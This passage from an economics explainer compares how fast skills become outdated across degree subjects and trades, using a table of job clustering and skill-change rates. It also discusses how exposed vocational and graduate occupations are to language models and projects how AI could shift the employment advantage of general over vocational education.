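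The model also predicts that fast learners will leave fast-changing careers, because what they learn there does not accumulate. More able graduates were more likely than others to work in technical jobs at 24, but no more likely by 40. Leaving a dated speciality can therefore limit the loss, at least for people with other options.

A job-specific degree does not necessarily become outdated quickly. The table compares how much graduates cluster in one type of job with how fast the skills in their early jobs change.

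| Subject | Share in the most common type of job | Rate of skill change |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Nearly two-thirds | 1.8 |
| Computer science | 58% | 4.1 |
| Engineering | 42% | 3.5 |
| Social sciences | 10% or less | 3.0 |
| Biology and life sciences | 10% or less | 2.8 |

Education and computer science both prepare students for a narrow range of jobs, but education is near the bottom of the scale for skill change and computer science is near the top. Many manual jobs also change slowly. Metal and plastic workers scored 2.1, although electronic equipment mechanics scored 3.8. The data cover manual jobs less fully than professional ones, but they do not support the assumption that vocational skills usually become outdated faster than academic ones.

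### Are manual trades safer now?

All of this evidence predates the spread of language models. The employment surveys end in 2012 and Deming and Noray's job adverts end in 2019, so they show how people with different schooling coped with earlier technology.

Manual trades now look safer from language models than many graduate jobs. In the 2023 exposure ratings, American occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship scored far below computer and mathematical occupations, although forecasts from the 2010s had implied the opposite.

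The trades look safer from language models because the work is physical, not because the skills are rare. Warehouse labourers have low exposure without rare skills, while programmers have rare skills and are still highly exposed. Building workers have low exposure and, in the German data, a specific skill bundle. They may therefore be unlikely to lose their jobs to a language model, but they could lose a lot if a robot replaced them.

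The low American score for apprenticeship occupations is a poor guide to vocational education in other countries. Apprenticeships in the United States lead mainly to manual trades, but many Swiss apprentices train for office work, which is highly exposed. An electrician and an office clerk can both have vocational qualifications but face very different risks from AI. Among academic subjects, Althoff and Reichardt project better outcomes for engineering and architecture than for law and philosophy.

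AI could also change the age at which general education begins to give workers an employment advantage over vocational education. In Hanushek and colleagues' simplest estimate, workers with general education start 6.9 points behind in employment and gain 2.1 points every ten years, so they overtake at age 49. If AI removed enough junior office jobs to put them another 4 points behind at the start, and the gap then shrank at the old rate, they would not overtake until about 68, when most people have retired. But if AI mainly reduced demand for clerks with vocational training, workers with general education would overtake earlier.
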